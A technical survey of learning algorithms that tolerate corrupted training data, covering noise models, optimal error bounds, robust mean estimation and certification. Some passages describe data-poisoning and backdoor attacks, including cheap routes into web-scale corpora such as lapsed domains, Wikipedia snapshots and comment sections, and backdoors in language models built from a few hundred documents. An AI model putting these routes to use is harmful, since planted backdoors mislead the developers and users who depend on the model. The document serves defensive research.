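# Learning algorithms that tolerate corrupted training data, and how provider certification can support them

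## How training data gets corrupted and what a robust algorithm promises

Robust learning algorithms fit models that stay accurate when part of the training data is false. The false data may be accidental, caused by a broken sensor or a careless annotator, or an attacker may have planted it, which security researchers call data poisoning. Statisticians began to develop a theory of the problem in the 1960s, and computer scientists took it up in the 1980s as a question about what machines can learn. It became a practical concern once companies started training models on text and images that strangers put on the web. Nearly every guarantee in the field requires the corrupted share of the data to stay below some bound, and the algorithm cannot verify from the data alone that it does.

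Five thermometers in one room read 18, 19, 20, 21 and 22 degrees. Their average is 20, and so is their median, the middle value when the readings are put in order. Then the first thermometer breaks and reports 1,000. The average jumps to 216.4, while the median moves only to 21. A larger false reading would raise the average further, without limit, but leave the median at 21. If three of the five thermometers break, however, the median can itself be a false reading.

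A learning algorithm faces the same problem, but it has to produce a rule rather than a single number. Its training data consist of examples, each pairing an input (an email, say) with a label (spam or not spam). The algorithm searches a family of candidate rules, called hypotheses, for one that will label new emails well. The standard method, empirical risk minimization (ERM), chooses the hypothesis that makes the fewest mistakes on the training data. The user cares about the test error, which is the probability that the hypothesis mislabels a fresh example from the clean source. It is written err(h) = Pr[h(x) ≠ c(x)], where h is the hypothesis, x a random input and c the true labelling rule. If the data are clean, the sample is large enough and the family of rules is not too rich, few training mistakes mean a low test error. Corruption breaks that link because ERM gives a planted example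 the same weight as a clean one.

### What the adversary sees and may change

How much harm corruption does depends on what information the errors can be based on and which parts of the data can be altered. Theorists use a handful of models of corruption, and in all of them η is the fraction of the data that is corrupted.

Random label noise, which Angluin and Laird (1988) studied in *Learning From Noisy Examples*, is the mildest form of corruption. Each label flips independently with some probability η below one half, the inputs stay unchanged, and no adversary is involved. Because every label is equally likely to flip, the true rule still makes the fewest mistakes on average, and a learner can find it with enough data. Blanc, Huang and colleagues (2025) report in *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* that researchers can modify many efficient algorithms to reach arbitrarily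 high accuracy under this noise, at any noise rate safely below one half.

The statistician Peter Huber proposed a different model in 1964. Each observation comes from the clean distribution P with probability 1 − η and from an unknown contaminating distribution Q with probability η, so the data follow the mixture (1 − η)P + ηQ. Q can be any distribution, but it stays fixed while the sample arrives, so whoever chose it cannot react to particular observations. The clean observations are not altered. Huber had gross measurement errors in mind and treated η as known.

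In the malicious noise model, which dates back to Valiant's *Learning Disjunction of Conjunctions* (1985), an adversary gets the chance to corrupt each training example with probability η. When it does, it may replace the whole example, both input and label, with anything. *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, by Kearns and Li, gives this adversary unlimited computing power and knowledge of the true rule, the distribution and the learning algorithm's internal state. The adversary cannot choose which examples to replace or foresee which ones it will get the chance to replace. Kearns and Li adopt this pessimistic model mainly to cover accidental errors, such as those from an occasionally faulty teacher or unreliable communication equipment. They argue that errors may be rare but still corrupt the data in unpredictable ways when they occur. An algorithm that assumes errors take some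 convenient form has no protection against other kinds.

*PAC learning with nasty noise* (Bshouty, Eiron and Kushilevitz, 2002) removed the last of those restrictions. Its adversary sees the entire clean sample, then replaces any examples it chooses with arbitrary ones. In the original definition, the number of replacements is random, with the same distribution as the number of heads in the malicious model's coin flips. *Efficient Robust Learning at the Information-Theoretic Limit* (Klivans, Tikhonov and colleagues, 2026) instead caps this number at an η fraction of the sample and calls the model bounded contamination. Its results hold for both versions.

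Choosing which examples to corrupt helps an adversary mainly by letting it delete particular ones. Suppose 1,000 training emails include 20 from a particular bank, and η is 2%. A malicious adversary replaces about 20 emails picked at random, and on average fewer than one of them comes from the bank. A nasty adversary can replace about as many but picks them itself, so it can remove all 20 of the bank's emails, leaving the learner with no honest example of that bank's mail.

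Whether this extra power matters to algorithms that run in reasonable time was an open question until Blanc, Huang, Malkin and Servedio showed that it depends on whether the algorithm has to work for every distribution of inputs. If it does, the two models are nearly equivalent, since any class of rules that is efficiently learnable under malicious noise is also efficiently learnable under nasty noise at the same rate, with a somewhat larger error. If the distribution is fixed in advance, then under a standard cryptographic assumption, for any factor r, there is a class that a fast algorithm can learn to high accuracy with malicious noise at rate η, but that no fast algorithm can learn to even 51% accuracy with nasty noise at rate η/r.

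Those classes are artificial, built from cryptographic functions and error-correcting codes. The gap shrinks to a factor of two for a more natural group of algorithms, those whose output does not change when someone adds the same input twice with opposite labels. Against these algorithms, a malicious adversary can imitate a deletion by adding a copy of the example with the opposite label, which cancels it. Replacing an example then takes two corruptions, one to cancel the original and one to insert the replacement. So if such an algorithm tolerates 4% malicious noise on a fixed distribution, it yields a learner that tolerates just under 2% nasty noise.

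Other models restrict what the adversary can change. In some, the adversary chooses which labels to flip but cannot alter the inputs. *Robust Learning with Optimal Error* (Blanc, 2026) treats two closely related versions, called agnostic noise and nasty classification noise. Either would suit a company that gathers its own photographs and pays strangers to label them. In contrast, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning (NIST, 2025) describes "clean-label" attacks, in which the attacker supplies inputs but does not control the labels. Malware detectors can be attacked this way because anyone can submit a file to a threat-intelligence platform, and antivirus software then labels it.

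*Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (2017) assumes that the attacker can add examples but cannot alter existing ones, because a site collecting product reviews takes in new data all the time, whereas changing old data would require a break-in. It also assumes that the attacker has full knowledge of the clean data and the defence, because security that depends on secrecy tends not to last. Assuming full knowledge seems the right default for a guarantee, even if most real attackers know less.

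### What the attacker wants

The models above leave out the attacker's purpose, which matters a good deal in choosing a guarantee. NIST distinguishes attacks that degrade a model's overall performance from attacks that change its behaviour on selected inputs.

General degradation makes the model useless. In an early attack on spam filters, researchers wrote training emails that would be labeled spam but contained long runs of words from legitimate mail. The filter learned to associate those words with spam and began blocking legitimate messages. An operator who tracks overall accuracy will usually notice such an attack.

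Targeted poisoning is meant to change the output on a few chosen inputs while leaving average accuracy intact, so measuring average accuracy does not reveal it. NIST cites an incident at VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service, where someone submitted many similar but not identical samples of one ransomware family, which caused that family to be misclassified. Some targeted attacks are aimed at a whole subpopulation, such as all inputs that share certain features. The number of poisoned examples they need is proportional to the size of the group, so attacking a small group takes few examples.

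A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. BadNets, the first such attack, published in 2017, added a small patch to some training images and changed their labels to a chosen class. The trained classifier then assigned any image with the patch to that class. Later work used sunglasses and earrings as triggers against facial recognition. A backdoor attacker can choose the victim input after training, by attaching the trigger to it, whereas targeted poisoning requires the attacker to know the input, or the group it belongs to, at training time.

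### Three kinds of promise

The oldest promise is a bound on average error. In the form Klivans and colleagues use, the learner must, with probability at least 1 − δ, output a hypothesis with test error at most η + ε. Here δ is a small chance of failure, and ε is the excess error, which shrinks as the sample grows. For weaker algorithms, the bound contains a multiple of η instead of η itself.

ERM itself has a guarantee of this type. Suppose an adversary replaces 50 of 1,000 clean examples, so that η is 5%, and the true rule belongs to the family that ERM searches. The true rule makes at most 50 mistakes on the corrupted data, so the hypothesis that ERM picks also makes at most 50. In the worst case, all 50 are on honest examples that remain. The hypothesis may also be wrong on the 50 honest examples that the adversary removed, because they were not in the training data. It therefore makes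 at most 100 mistakes on the original 1,000 examples, an error rate of 2η, and going from the sample to fresh data adds ε.

A bound on average error directly limits general degradation, but it protects much less against targeted errors and even less against backdoors. A spam filter with a guaranteed error of at most 1% may still misjudge 1,000 emails out of 100,000, and the guarantee doesn't stop an attacker from making all 1,000 come from the same bank. Test error is an average over clean inputs, which almost never contain a backdoor's trigger, so a model can have a test error of almost zero and a backdoor that works every time.

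Defending against targeted poisoning requires a guarantee about individual predictions. A robustness certificate is a mathematical guarantee that the model's answer on one given input would stay the same, or stay correct, if an attacker had altered up to a stated number of training examples. These guarantees differ because an answer can stay the same and still be wrong. Proving that an answer is correct requires the true label, which a developer has for a test set but not for new inputs. Certificates of this type can also cover backdoors, but only if the certificate is for the input with its trigger attached. For example, a certificate for a photograph of a stop sign does not cover the same photograph with a sticker on the sign.

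The remaining promise applies when many participants train one model together. Each computes an update from its own data, and a server combines the updates. Some participants may be Byzantine workers, which can send anything. In each round, a robust server keeps the combined update within a bounded distance of what the honest participants alone would have produced, whatever the others send. This mainly prevents general degradation, where a few participants wreck the model or stop it from learning. It limits targeted attacks and backdoors but does not rule them out, because an attacker can keep every malicious update within the tolerated distance and push in the same direction round after round. NIST reports that motivated adversaries have got past defences of this type by taking the defence's limits into account when designing the attack.

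### How outsiders reach training data

Researchers long assumed that attackers could tamper with training data. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*. Many large image collections are lists of web addresses from which each user downloads the pictures. When a domain on the list lapses, whoever buys it controls what later users download from it. The team calculated that $60 would have bought control over 0.01% of either LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two popular collections. For $1,000, an attacker could have controlled at least 0.02% to 0.79% of the images in each of the ten collections studied. Wikipedia is vulnerable in a different way, because it publishes periodic copies of its articles, and a copy may preserve a false edit that volunteers soon revert.

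These findings have since entered official advice. NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), which the US National Security Agency issued in May 2025 with partner agencies from the United States, Australia, New Zealand and Britain, estimates that enough control for effective poisoning costs roughly $1,000 in many instances and as little as $60 in some. It adds that attackers could have poisoned as much as 6.5% of Wikipedia. A corrupted fraction of 0.01% barely affects a bound on average error, since by the count above it adds only 0.02 percentage points for ERM. But Carlini and colleagues point to earlier experiments in which targeted attacks and backdoors worked at rates as low as 0.001%. A bound on average error does not cover these cheap attacks.

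Language models train on far more than Wikipedia. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) gives the best available estimate of how much of the wider web an attacker could poison, based on public comment sections. Of about 182,000 pages sampled from Common Crawl, a public web archive that many developers train on, 3.4% had comments. When the researchers replaced existing comments with their own text, it survived conversion to plain text in 71.9% of cases, and 5.5% of what remained passed the quality filters. Multiplying these three rates gives about 0.13% of documents, roughly twice Wikipedia's share of the same training corpus (0.067%). Backdoor experiments on language models have needed only about 250 documents.

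The estimate comes from a simulation, since the researchers posted nothing on live sites. It assumes one openly published filtering pipeline and may be too high where websites block automated posting. Automatically placed advertisements did not work as a route into the corpus, because the crawler saves the page before the advertisement loads.

In 2023 Carlini and colleagues knew of no real attack on a web-scale dataset, and two years later NIST still called poisoning difficult to mount in practice. The cases NIST documents, including Microsoft's chatbot Tay and Google's spam filter, involve systems that kept learning from their users. The NSA guidance, though, describes the web-scale techniques as reasonably straightforward. Both judgements can be true if placing text in a dataset is easy but getting a particular result from it is harder.

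Some people now openly try to corrupt training data. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) covers the tools they run to feed bad text or code to AI companies' crawlers. In the online discussions it analyses, 11 threads include claims that the output gets through the filters on training data, and 16 include predictions that the filters will remove it.

These figures describe how much of each source an attacker could have controlled, from 0.01% for an image collection to 6.5% for Wikipedia, and are not measurements of η. A developer who has only the finished corpus can't tell which figure applies, if any. Someone who knows where each part came from and who had the chance to alter it along the way is better placed to set a bound. Provider certification, a supplier's formal statement about the integrity of the data it supplies, could draw on this knowledge.

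## The lowest error any learner can reach

Under nasty noise, ERM's error is at most 2η plus a small excess. No algorithm can guarantee a lower error if its hypothesis is deterministic, meaning it gives each input one fixed label. The proof uses only two candidate rules and one input that occurs often.

### Two rules that produce the same data

Suppose one newsletter makes up 20% of all mail. One rule labels it spam, another labels it legitimate, and both rules give the same label to every other email. The adversary controls 10% of the data. A clean sample of 1,000 emails contains about 200 copies of the newsletter, all with the same label, and the adversary flips the label on 100 of them. The learner then has about 100 copies marked spam and 100 marked legitimate, whichever rule is true. The other emails can't show which rule is true, because both rules label them the same way, and a larger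 sample would have the same even split. Whichever label the hypothesis gives the newsletter is wrong under one of the two rules, and in that case the hypothesis mislabels 20% of future mail.

The same argument works for any η if the newsletter's share is 2η. The worst-case error of a deterministic hypothesis is therefore at least 2η, as Bshouty and colleagues proved. The adversary in the example only flips labels, so the limit also holds when the adversary can't change inputs.

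Under malicious noise, the adversary can only add false copies of the newsletter when its turn comes. It cannot choose honest copies and falsify them. Of 1,000 examples, about 100 are the adversary's and 900 are honest. Its 100 false copies create an even split only if the honest examples include 100 copies of the newsletter, so the newsletter must make up 100/900, or 11.1%, of the mail. If w is that share, the condition is (1 − η)w = η, which gives w = η/(1 − η). This is the limit Kearns and Li found. ERM attains it too, since at worst all 100 of its mistakes fall on the 900 honest examples.

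Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, works through the proof and restates the result as a limit on the noise rate. A learner that must get its error below w can tolerate malicious noise only at rates below w/(1 + w). An error below 1% therefore requires a corrupted fraction below 0.99%, however much data the learner has. The proof applies to any family of rules in which two rules agree on one input and disagree on another, which includes almost every family used in practice.

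### What a coin toss gains

If the data are evenly split, the learner could toss a coin each time the newsletter arrives. It would then mislabel about half the copies under either rule, for an error of 10% instead of 20%. Such a hypothesis is called randomized. It gives each possible label a probability for each input, and its error includes the chance of choosing the wrong label.

It was much harder to show that randomization helps in general, when the learner doesn't know which inputs the adversary has attacked. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues showed in 1999 that, under malicious noise, no learner can get its error below half the deterministic limit. They could reach that half only with more examples than there are possible inputs, and with a reasonable number of examples they reached six sevenths. Blanc closed the gap in April 2026 and found the best possible errors for several other kinds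 of corruption.

| Corruption | Deterministic limit | Randomized limit | At η = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious noise | η/(1 − η) | ½ · η/(1 − η) | 11.1% against 5.6% |
| Nasty noise, input distribution unknown | 2η | 1.5η | 20% against 15% |
| Nasty noise, input distribution known | 2η | η | 20% against 10% |
| Adversarial changes to labels only | 2η | η | 20% against 10% |

All of these leave out the excess error ε. In the third row, a trusted unlabelled sample can replace knowledge of the distribution.

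A developer who needs fixed answers can often keep most of the gain by tossing the coin once for each input and recording the result. Blanc shows that if no single input makes up more than a fraction p of the data, this adds an error of order √p, up to a factor that depends on the allowed chance of failure. If each input makes up at most a millionth of the data, √p is 0.1%. The deterministic limit of 2η is therefore a problem only when some inputs are common.

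### The loss function and the minimax step

Blanc's learner for malicious noise looks for a hypothesis that satisfies one condition for every rule c in the family, without trying to identify the corrupted examples. The hypothesis's expected number of mistakes on the examples that c fits must be at most half the number of examples that c does not fit.

The true rule is one of these candidates, and it fits every honest example. If the adversary controls 100 of 1,000 examples, the true rule fails to fit at most those 100, so the hypothesis makes at most 50 expected mistakes on the 900 honest ones, an error of at most 5.6%. The honest examples are a random sample of clean data, so the error on fresh inputs is about the same.

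To write the condition as a loss function, let the two labels be +1 and −1, and let h̄(x) be the average label that the hypothesis gives to x. For a received sample S, the loss is

ℓ(c, h̄) = average over (x, y) in S of [c(x)y(2 − h̄(x)y) − h̄(x)y].

An example that c fits contributes four times the hypothesis's chance of getting it wrong, and an example that c does not fit contributes −2. The loss is therefore zero or less exactly when the condition holds. The formula does not include the corrupted fraction η, so the learner can run without knowing it. But a user who has no bound on η cannot tell what error the hypothesis might have.

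Blanc uses von Neumann's minimax theorem, a result about two-player games, to prove that one hypothesis can meet the condition for every rule at once. One player picks a hypothesis and the other picks a rule, trying to make the loss positive. Suppose that for any known probability distribution over rules, the first player can choose a hypothesis that keeps the average loss at zero or below. The theorem then implies that a single randomized hypothesis keeps the loss at zero or below against every rule. This makes the problem much easier, because each hypothesis can be chosen for a known distribution.

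If rules that call a certain email spam have 60% of the weight in a lottery, Blanc's formula allows answering "spam" with any probability between two thirds and three quarters, such as 70%. If the email arrived marked as spam, the rules that fit that label have 60% of the weight and the answer is wrong 30% of the time, so the average is 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18 mistakes. The limit is half the weight of the rules that don't fit, or 0.20. If the email arrived marked as legitimate, the average is 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28 and the limit is 0.30. Always giving the majority's answer would exceed the limit when the label is "legitimate", and following one rule drawn from the lottery would exceed it when the label is "spam". Blanc gets a probability in the allowed range mainly by drawing seven rules from the lottery and taking their majority vote.

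The learner finds a suitable lottery by repeatedly looking for the rule with the largest loss and shifting some weight towards it. Finding this rule is an ERM problem on reweighted data, so Blanc assumes an ERM oracle, a subroutine that returns the best-fitting rule for any dataset. The learner calls the oracle a number of times proportional to 1/ε and uses a number of examples proportional to d/ε². Here d is the VC dimension of the family, a standard measure of its richness, defined as the size of the largest set of inputs that the family can label in every possible way.

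### When the adversary can delete examples

With nasty noise, the same learner has an error of at most 1.5η. For 1,000 examples and η at 10%, it is expected to make at most 50 mistakes on the honest examples that remain. It may also be wrong on all 100 that the adversary removed, so the expected total is at most 150 out of 1,000, or 15%.

No learner can improve on this without knowing how often each input should occur. Suppose 1,000 clean emails include 100 copies of a bank's notice, 100 copies of a shop's newsletter and 800 emails that each appear once, and that the family of rules allows any labelling of them. The adversary replaces all 100 copies of the notice with one wrongly labelled copy of it and 99 wrongly labelled copies of the newsletter. The newsletter's labels are now almost evenly split, and 801 emails appear once, one of them with a false label. The learner can't tell which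 one, and rejecting all 801 labels would cause more errors than accepting them. It therefore mislabels every future copy of the bank's notice, which makes up 10% of future mail, and guessing the newsletter's label at random adds errors on another 5%.

Even an unlabeled sample of clean mail would expose the deletion, because the bank's notice would make up 10% of the sample but appear only once in the training set. The learner could then ignore that copy's label and toss a coin for both the notice and the newsletter, for a total error of 10%.

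Blanc's general method estimates, for each rule c, how much of the data the adversary must have changed if c were true. Roughly, the estimate is the largest value, over sets of inputs F, of

Pr_S[c(x) ≠ y or x ∈ F] − Pr_D[x ∈ F],

where S is the received sample and D the clean distribution. It counts both labels that contradict c and inputs that turn up too often. In the example, take c to be the true rule and F to contain only the newsletter. The newsletter and the false copy of the notice make up 20% of the training set, and the newsletter's proper share is 10%, so the estimate is 10%, exactly what the adversary changed. The learner then looks for a hypothesis whose error, if c were true, would be no larger than the estimate for c, up to ε. A second minimax argument shows that such a hypothesis exists. For the true rule the estimate is at most about η, so the error is too.

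Blanc's proof needs few examples, but it finds that hypothesis by searching through mixtures of majority votes, and no one knew how to do this quickly, even with an ERM oracle. Klivans and colleagues solved this problem in September 2026 by replacing the search with a sequence of rounds. In each round, the algorithm has a probability distribution over rules, and its hypothesis gives each input the majority label under that distribution. It then scores every rule by how far the hypothesis's error, if that rule were true, exceeds the corruption that the rule would require. Blanc's argument shows that the average score under the distribution is close to zero or below in every round.

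After each round, one call to the ERM oracle finds a high-scoring rule, and the lottery moves towards it. The update method, online Frank–Wolfe, ensures that no fixed rule does much better than the lottery. After T rounds the total gap is at most of order T^(3/4), so the gap per round shrinks towards zero. This holds for the true rule too, even though the algorithm never identifies it. Averaged over all rounds, the error under the true rule is therefore at most η plus a small excess. The final hypothesis uses the majority vote from a round picked at random.

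The ERM oracle is still an assumption. Even for linear classifiers, which separate two classes with a flat boundary, ERM is NP-hard in the worst case, so a fast general method is unlikely to exist. Klivans and colleagues avoid the oracle when the clean inputs follow a well-behaved distribution, such as a Gaussian, and low-degree polynomials approximate the rules well. Earlier efficient algorithms for this setting had errors of 2η or more. However, the running time for a linear classifier on Gaussian data with n features grows roughly as n raised to the power 1/ε². At an excess error ε of 10%, the exponent is about 100, before constants and logarithmic factors, so for now the result is theoretical.

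### Attacks on a chosen input

All the limits so far assume that the adversary does not know which input the learner will be tested on next. In targeted poisoning, the adversary knows that input and can use all the corruption it is allowed to cause an error on it.

Suppose 100 newsletters each make up 0.1% of the mail, and the adversary controls 0.1% of the training data. Without a target, it can erase one newsletter from the data and affect 0.1% of future mail. If it knows which newsletter is about to arrive, it can erase that one, and the learner has to guess its label. All 100 newsletters, or 10% of the mail, are then open to attack. *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning* (Hanneke, Karbasi and colleagues, 2022) proves that this reasoning gives the right order of magnitude in general. If some rule in the family labels the clean data perfectly, the best achievable error is proportional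 to dη.

The error can be much higher in the agnostic setting, where even the best rule in the family may make mistakes on clean data. Hanneke and colleagues found that an adversary with a small budget can push the error of any deterministic learner close to 100% in this setting. For example, a learner might see a record of 10,000 fair coin tosses and have to predict the next one. The adversary knows the next result and can alter the record before the learner sees it. The number of heads is almost always within 150 of 5,000, so by changing little more than 150 tosses, about 1.5% of the record, the adversary can nearly always make the wrong side the majority. A learner that predicts the majority side is then wrong almost every time, although random guessing would be right half the time.

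Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues (2025), in *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning*, showed that randomization prevents this collapse. Their learner picks a rule at random, with a probability that falls exponentially with the number of mistakes the rule makes on the training data. For the coin, the probability of predicting heads then rises gradually with the share of heads in the record, so altering a few tosses changes it only a little. If it rises too gradually, the learner will often be wrong about biased coins. The best compromise is to spread the rise over a range of about √η on either side of one half. Changing a fraction η of the record then changes the probability of predicting heads by about η/√η = √η.

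For a family of VC dimension d, the excess error, meaning the error beyond that of the best rule in the family, is about √(dη), because the adversary can concentrate its corruptions on the examples that matter for the target. Chornomaz and colleagues proved that no learner can do better, apart from logarithmic factors. Collecting more data does not remove this excess error. A suitably designed learner has the same guarantee even if the adversary sees its random numbers before attacking.

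These bounds allow large accuracy losses for rich families. At η = 0.01%, the share of a popular image collection that $60 would have bought, a family with d = 100 could lose about 10 percentage points of accuracy. Once d reaches 10,000, the bound allows complete failure, and the VC dimension of a large neural network is far higher than that. These losses are for worst-case distributions and may be smaller on ordinary data.

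A learner can also report how much corruption each of its predictions can withstand. *Robustly-reliable learners under poisoning attacks* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2022) presents a learner that attaches a corruption level to each predicted label. The label is guaranteed to be correct if the adversary changed no more than that share of the data and the true rule belongs to the assumed family. The assumption about the family allows the guarantee to cover a new input whose true label is unknown.

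The method compares two runs of ERM, one over rules that classify the email as spam and the other over rules that classify it as legitimate. Suppose that on 1,000 examples the best rule from the first run makes 5 mistakes and the best from the second makes 40. If the email were legitimate, the adversary would have had to corrupt at least 40 examples to produce these data. The learner therefore answers "spam" with a level of 3.9%. Computing this level doesn't require knowing η, but a user needs a bound on η to act on it.

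The number of inputs that get a useful level depends on the family. Balcan and colleagues proved that an input is safe at level η exactly when it gets the same label from every rule in the family that differs from the true one on at most 2η of the clean sample. If one of those rules labels the input differently, the adversary can relabel half of the examples on which that rule and the true one differ, so that both fit the data equally well. For linear classifiers on inputs spread evenly over a ball in 9 dimensions, with 1% of a large dataset poisoned, more than 80% of inputs are safe. In 100 dimensions, the same formula guarantees safety for only about 34%.

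### Added examples with correct labels

In all of these arguments, the harm comes from false labels or missing examples. *Learning with Monotone Adversarial Corruptions* (Larsen, Pabbaraju and Shetty, 2026) studies the case where every label is correct and nothing is missing. The adversary looks at n clean examples, then adds inputs of its choice with their true labels. The learner's error is still measured only on the clean distribution. Even these correctly labeled additions can defeat algorithms that are optimal on clean data.

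The one-inclusion graph algorithm is the clearest failure. Its guarantee assumes that a test input is interchangeable with the training inputs. On clean data, its average error is proportional to d/n, the best possible rate. An adversary who adds as many examples as there are clean ones can keep that error at 25% however large n is, even for a family of VC dimension 1. If the adversary must choose the additions without seeing the clean sample, the algorithm keeps its original rate. The harm comes from additions tailored to the clean data, which can also occur without an attacker when developers inspect a dataset and then select more data to add to it.

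Other optimal algorithms train on overlapping subsets of the data and take a majority vote. Adding a constant number of examples harms them much less, raising their error only from the order of d/n to the order of (d/n) log(n/d). ERM already has that slightly worse rate and keeps it no matter how many correct examples the adversary adds, because the true rule still makes no mistakes on the data, so any rule that ERM returns must also fit all the clean examples. Larsen and colleagues don't know whether some other learner could recover the d/n rate. Their counterexamples apply to particular algorithms, and simple methods solve the same problems perfectly.

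ERM's protection covers only average error on inputs the adversary did not know in advance. Balcan and colleagues point to 2018 experiments in which attackers added only correctly labelled examples and still caused errors on inputs they had chosen.

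## Estimating an average in many dimensions

The learners that reach the best possible errors rely on an ERM oracle, and no fast oracle exists for most families of rules. Developers usually train models by gradient descent instead, which improves a model through many small corrections. Each correction is an average over training examples, so computing that average robustly makes the training robust.

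A model has d adjustable numbers, called parameters. The gradient for one example is a list of d numbers, each giving the rate at which the model's loss on that example changes with one parameter. The algorithm averages the gradients of many examples and moves the parameters a short way in the opposite direction. A single corrupted example with a large enough gradient can move that average to any value.

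*Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (Diakonikolas and Kane, 2019) describes a remedy that replaces the ordinary average of the gradients with a robust one at every training step. If the gradients of honest examples have bounded variance in every direction, training ends at a point where the gradient on clean data is at most of order √η. In linear regression, under mild conditions on the inputs, the fitted coefficients are then within order √η of the true ones. A neural network's loss can have many valleys and plateaus, so for neural networks the guarantee means only that training stops somewhere nearly flat. Computing a robust average at every step is slow. A faster variant called SEVER, covered in the next section, filters the data only after ordinary training has converged.

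### Averages of single numbers

When each data point is a single number and the clean values follow a Gaussian distribution (the bell curve) with variance 1, the median of a large corrupted sample lies within order η of the true mean. No estimator can beat that order, because two bell curves whose centres are about η apart overlap so much that an adversary can add points to each and produce the same mixture, just as two labelling rules could produce the same training emails.

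The median works less well on skewed data. Suppose 90% of examples have a gradient of 0 for some parameter and 10% have a gradient of 10. The mean is 1 but the median is 0, so a training method that used medians would never change this parameter, even with no corruption.

Median-of-means avoids much of this distortion. It splits the data at random into blocks of equal size, averages each block and returns the median of the block averages. If 20 of 1,000 examples are false and there are 50 blocks of 20, the false examples affect at most 20 blocks. At least 30 blocks are clean, so the median must lie within the range of their averages.

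*On the Optimality of the Median-of-Means Estimator under Adversarial Contamination* (de Juan and Mazuelas, 2025) shows how accurate this estimator is against an adversary who sees the data, which was previously known only for Gaussian data. If all we know about the clean distribution is that it has a finite standard deviation σ, the error on a large sample is of order σ√η, which is the best possible. For light-tailed data, where extreme values are very rare, the error is of order η^(2/3). On the same data, a trimmed mean, which discards the most extreme values before averaging, does better, with an error of order η√log(1/η). At η = 5% and σ = 1, the two light-tailed errors are about 0.14 and 0.09, ignoring constants.

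The shortfall comes from a tradeoff in block size. Averages of larger blocks are distributed more symmetrically, which brings their median closer to the mean, but each false example then spoils a larger share of the blocks. Symmetrical data don't need large blocks, and for a broad class of symmetrical distributions the error is of order η. For data with finite variance, the median-of-means guarantee holds for corruption up to η = 40%, compared with 13% in existing results for the trimmed mean.

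### Why simple fixes fail in many dimensions

Suppose each data point has 10,000 coordinates, and the clean points are Gaussian with mean zero and variance 1 in every direction. A typical clean point lies about 100 units from the centre, because its 10,000 squared coordinates average about 1, so they sum to about 10,000, or 100². An adversary replaces 5% of the points with copies of one point whose coordinates all equal 1. That point is also 100 units from the centre, and none of its coordinates is unusual.

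Pruning, which removes points that lie too far out, can't remove these copies without also removing a large share of the honest data. The copies shift the mean by 5% of 100, or 5 units. Taking the median of each coordinate separately does even worse. Each median moves only from 0 to 0.066, but 10,000 errors of that size combine to a distance of 6.6. The geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the data, moves by about 5.3.

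All three errors grow in proportion to η√d, even though both medians have a breakdown point of one half, the highest possible. The breakdown point is the corrupted fraction beyond which an adversary can make the error arbitrarily large. It does not measure how large the error can be below that fraction.

The Tukey median avoids the factor √d by looking for a point that is central along every direction, including the diagonals. In the example, the median along the diagonal that runs towards the planted copies is only 0.066, so a point 6.6 units out is clearly not central. The Tukey median's error is of order η in any number of dimensions, but computing it is NP-hard in general, and the best known algorithms take time exponential in d. *Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical* (Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues, 2017) quotes Peter Huber's 1997 complaint that the highly robust methods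 of the day seemed unable to handle even a regression with 2,000 rows and 50 columns.

### How the filter works

An algorithm can estimate the average well without finding every planted point. Planted points scattered in random directions largely cancel out, so only those that lie in a common direction can shift the average much, and these also increase the variance along that direction.

Suppose the clean points have variance 1 along some direction, and an adversary plants 5% of the data 10 units away along it, with the same spread as the clean points. The mean moves by 0.05 × 10 = 0.5. The variance rises from 1 to

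0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 1 + 0.05 × 0.95 × 10² = 5.75,

where the last term comes from the gap between the two groups. In general, planted points that move the mean by s must lie on average s/η away, which adds about s²/η to the variance. In the attack on 10,000 coordinates, the variance of each coordinate hardly changes, but the variance along the diagonal jumps from 1 to about 476.

*Robust Estimators in High Dimensions without the Computational Intractability* (Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues, 2016) turned this observation into an algorithm called the filter. After pruning the obvious outliers, the filter computes the covariance matrix, a d × d table that determines the variance along every direction. It then finds the direction of largest variance by computing the matrix's top eigenvector, a standard calculation that avoids checking directions one by one. If the variance along that direction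 is close to the expected value of 1, the filter stops and returns the ordinary mean of the remaining points. Otherwise it removes the points whose distance from the mean along that direction exceeds a cut-off, and starts again with a new covariance matrix.

"Close" means within order η log(1/η). If the excess variance is that small, the relation above limits the shift in the mean to order η√log(1/η). A much stricter test would not help, because an adversary can change the variance by about as much just by deleting the most extreme honest points.

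The filter chooses its cut-off so that it removes more planted points than honest ones. Along any direction, the share of honest points more than T units from the true mean is at most about 2e^(−T²/2). The filter looks for a T where the share of all points beyond it is more than 8e^(−T²/2), after allowing for the possible error in the current mean, so at most about a quarter of the points it removes are honest. Such a T always exists when the variance is too high. If the share of points beyond T were below this threshold for every T, too few planted points would lie far from the mean to account for the extra variance.

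In the example, with a million points, the filter could cut at 5 units from the current mean of 0.5. About 5% of the data lie beyond that, where a Gaussian would put only a few points in a million. The cut removes practically all 50,000 planted points and about three of the 950,000 honest ones. Harder attacks make the filter remove more honest points, but each round removes at least about three planted points for every honest one, so the total number of honest points removed stays below about a third of the number planted.

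The filter must run repeatedly because an adversary can use decoys. A few points placed far out on both sides of the centre leave the mean unchanged but create a large variance, so the direction of largest variance may not be the direction in which the mean has moved. The filter then removes the decoys and finds another direction in the next round. In the worst case, the number of rounds needed is roughly proportional to d.

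*Agnostic Estimation of Mean and Covariance* (Lai, Rao and Vempala, 2016) gives another solution to the decoy problem, found independently. After pruning, the planted points have too little total variance to inflate more than half of the directions by much. The algorithm therefore ranks the directions by variance, uses the ordinary mean for the lower half, and repeats the procedure on the upper half. With 10,000 dimensions, about 13 halvings leave a single direction, where the median is good enough. The error grows with √log d, which is about 3 when d, the number of dimensions, is 10,000. The method also covers distributions with much heavier tails than a Gaussian, and it processed 5,000 points in 500 dimensions within a couple of seconds on a laptop.

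### What the estimators guarantee

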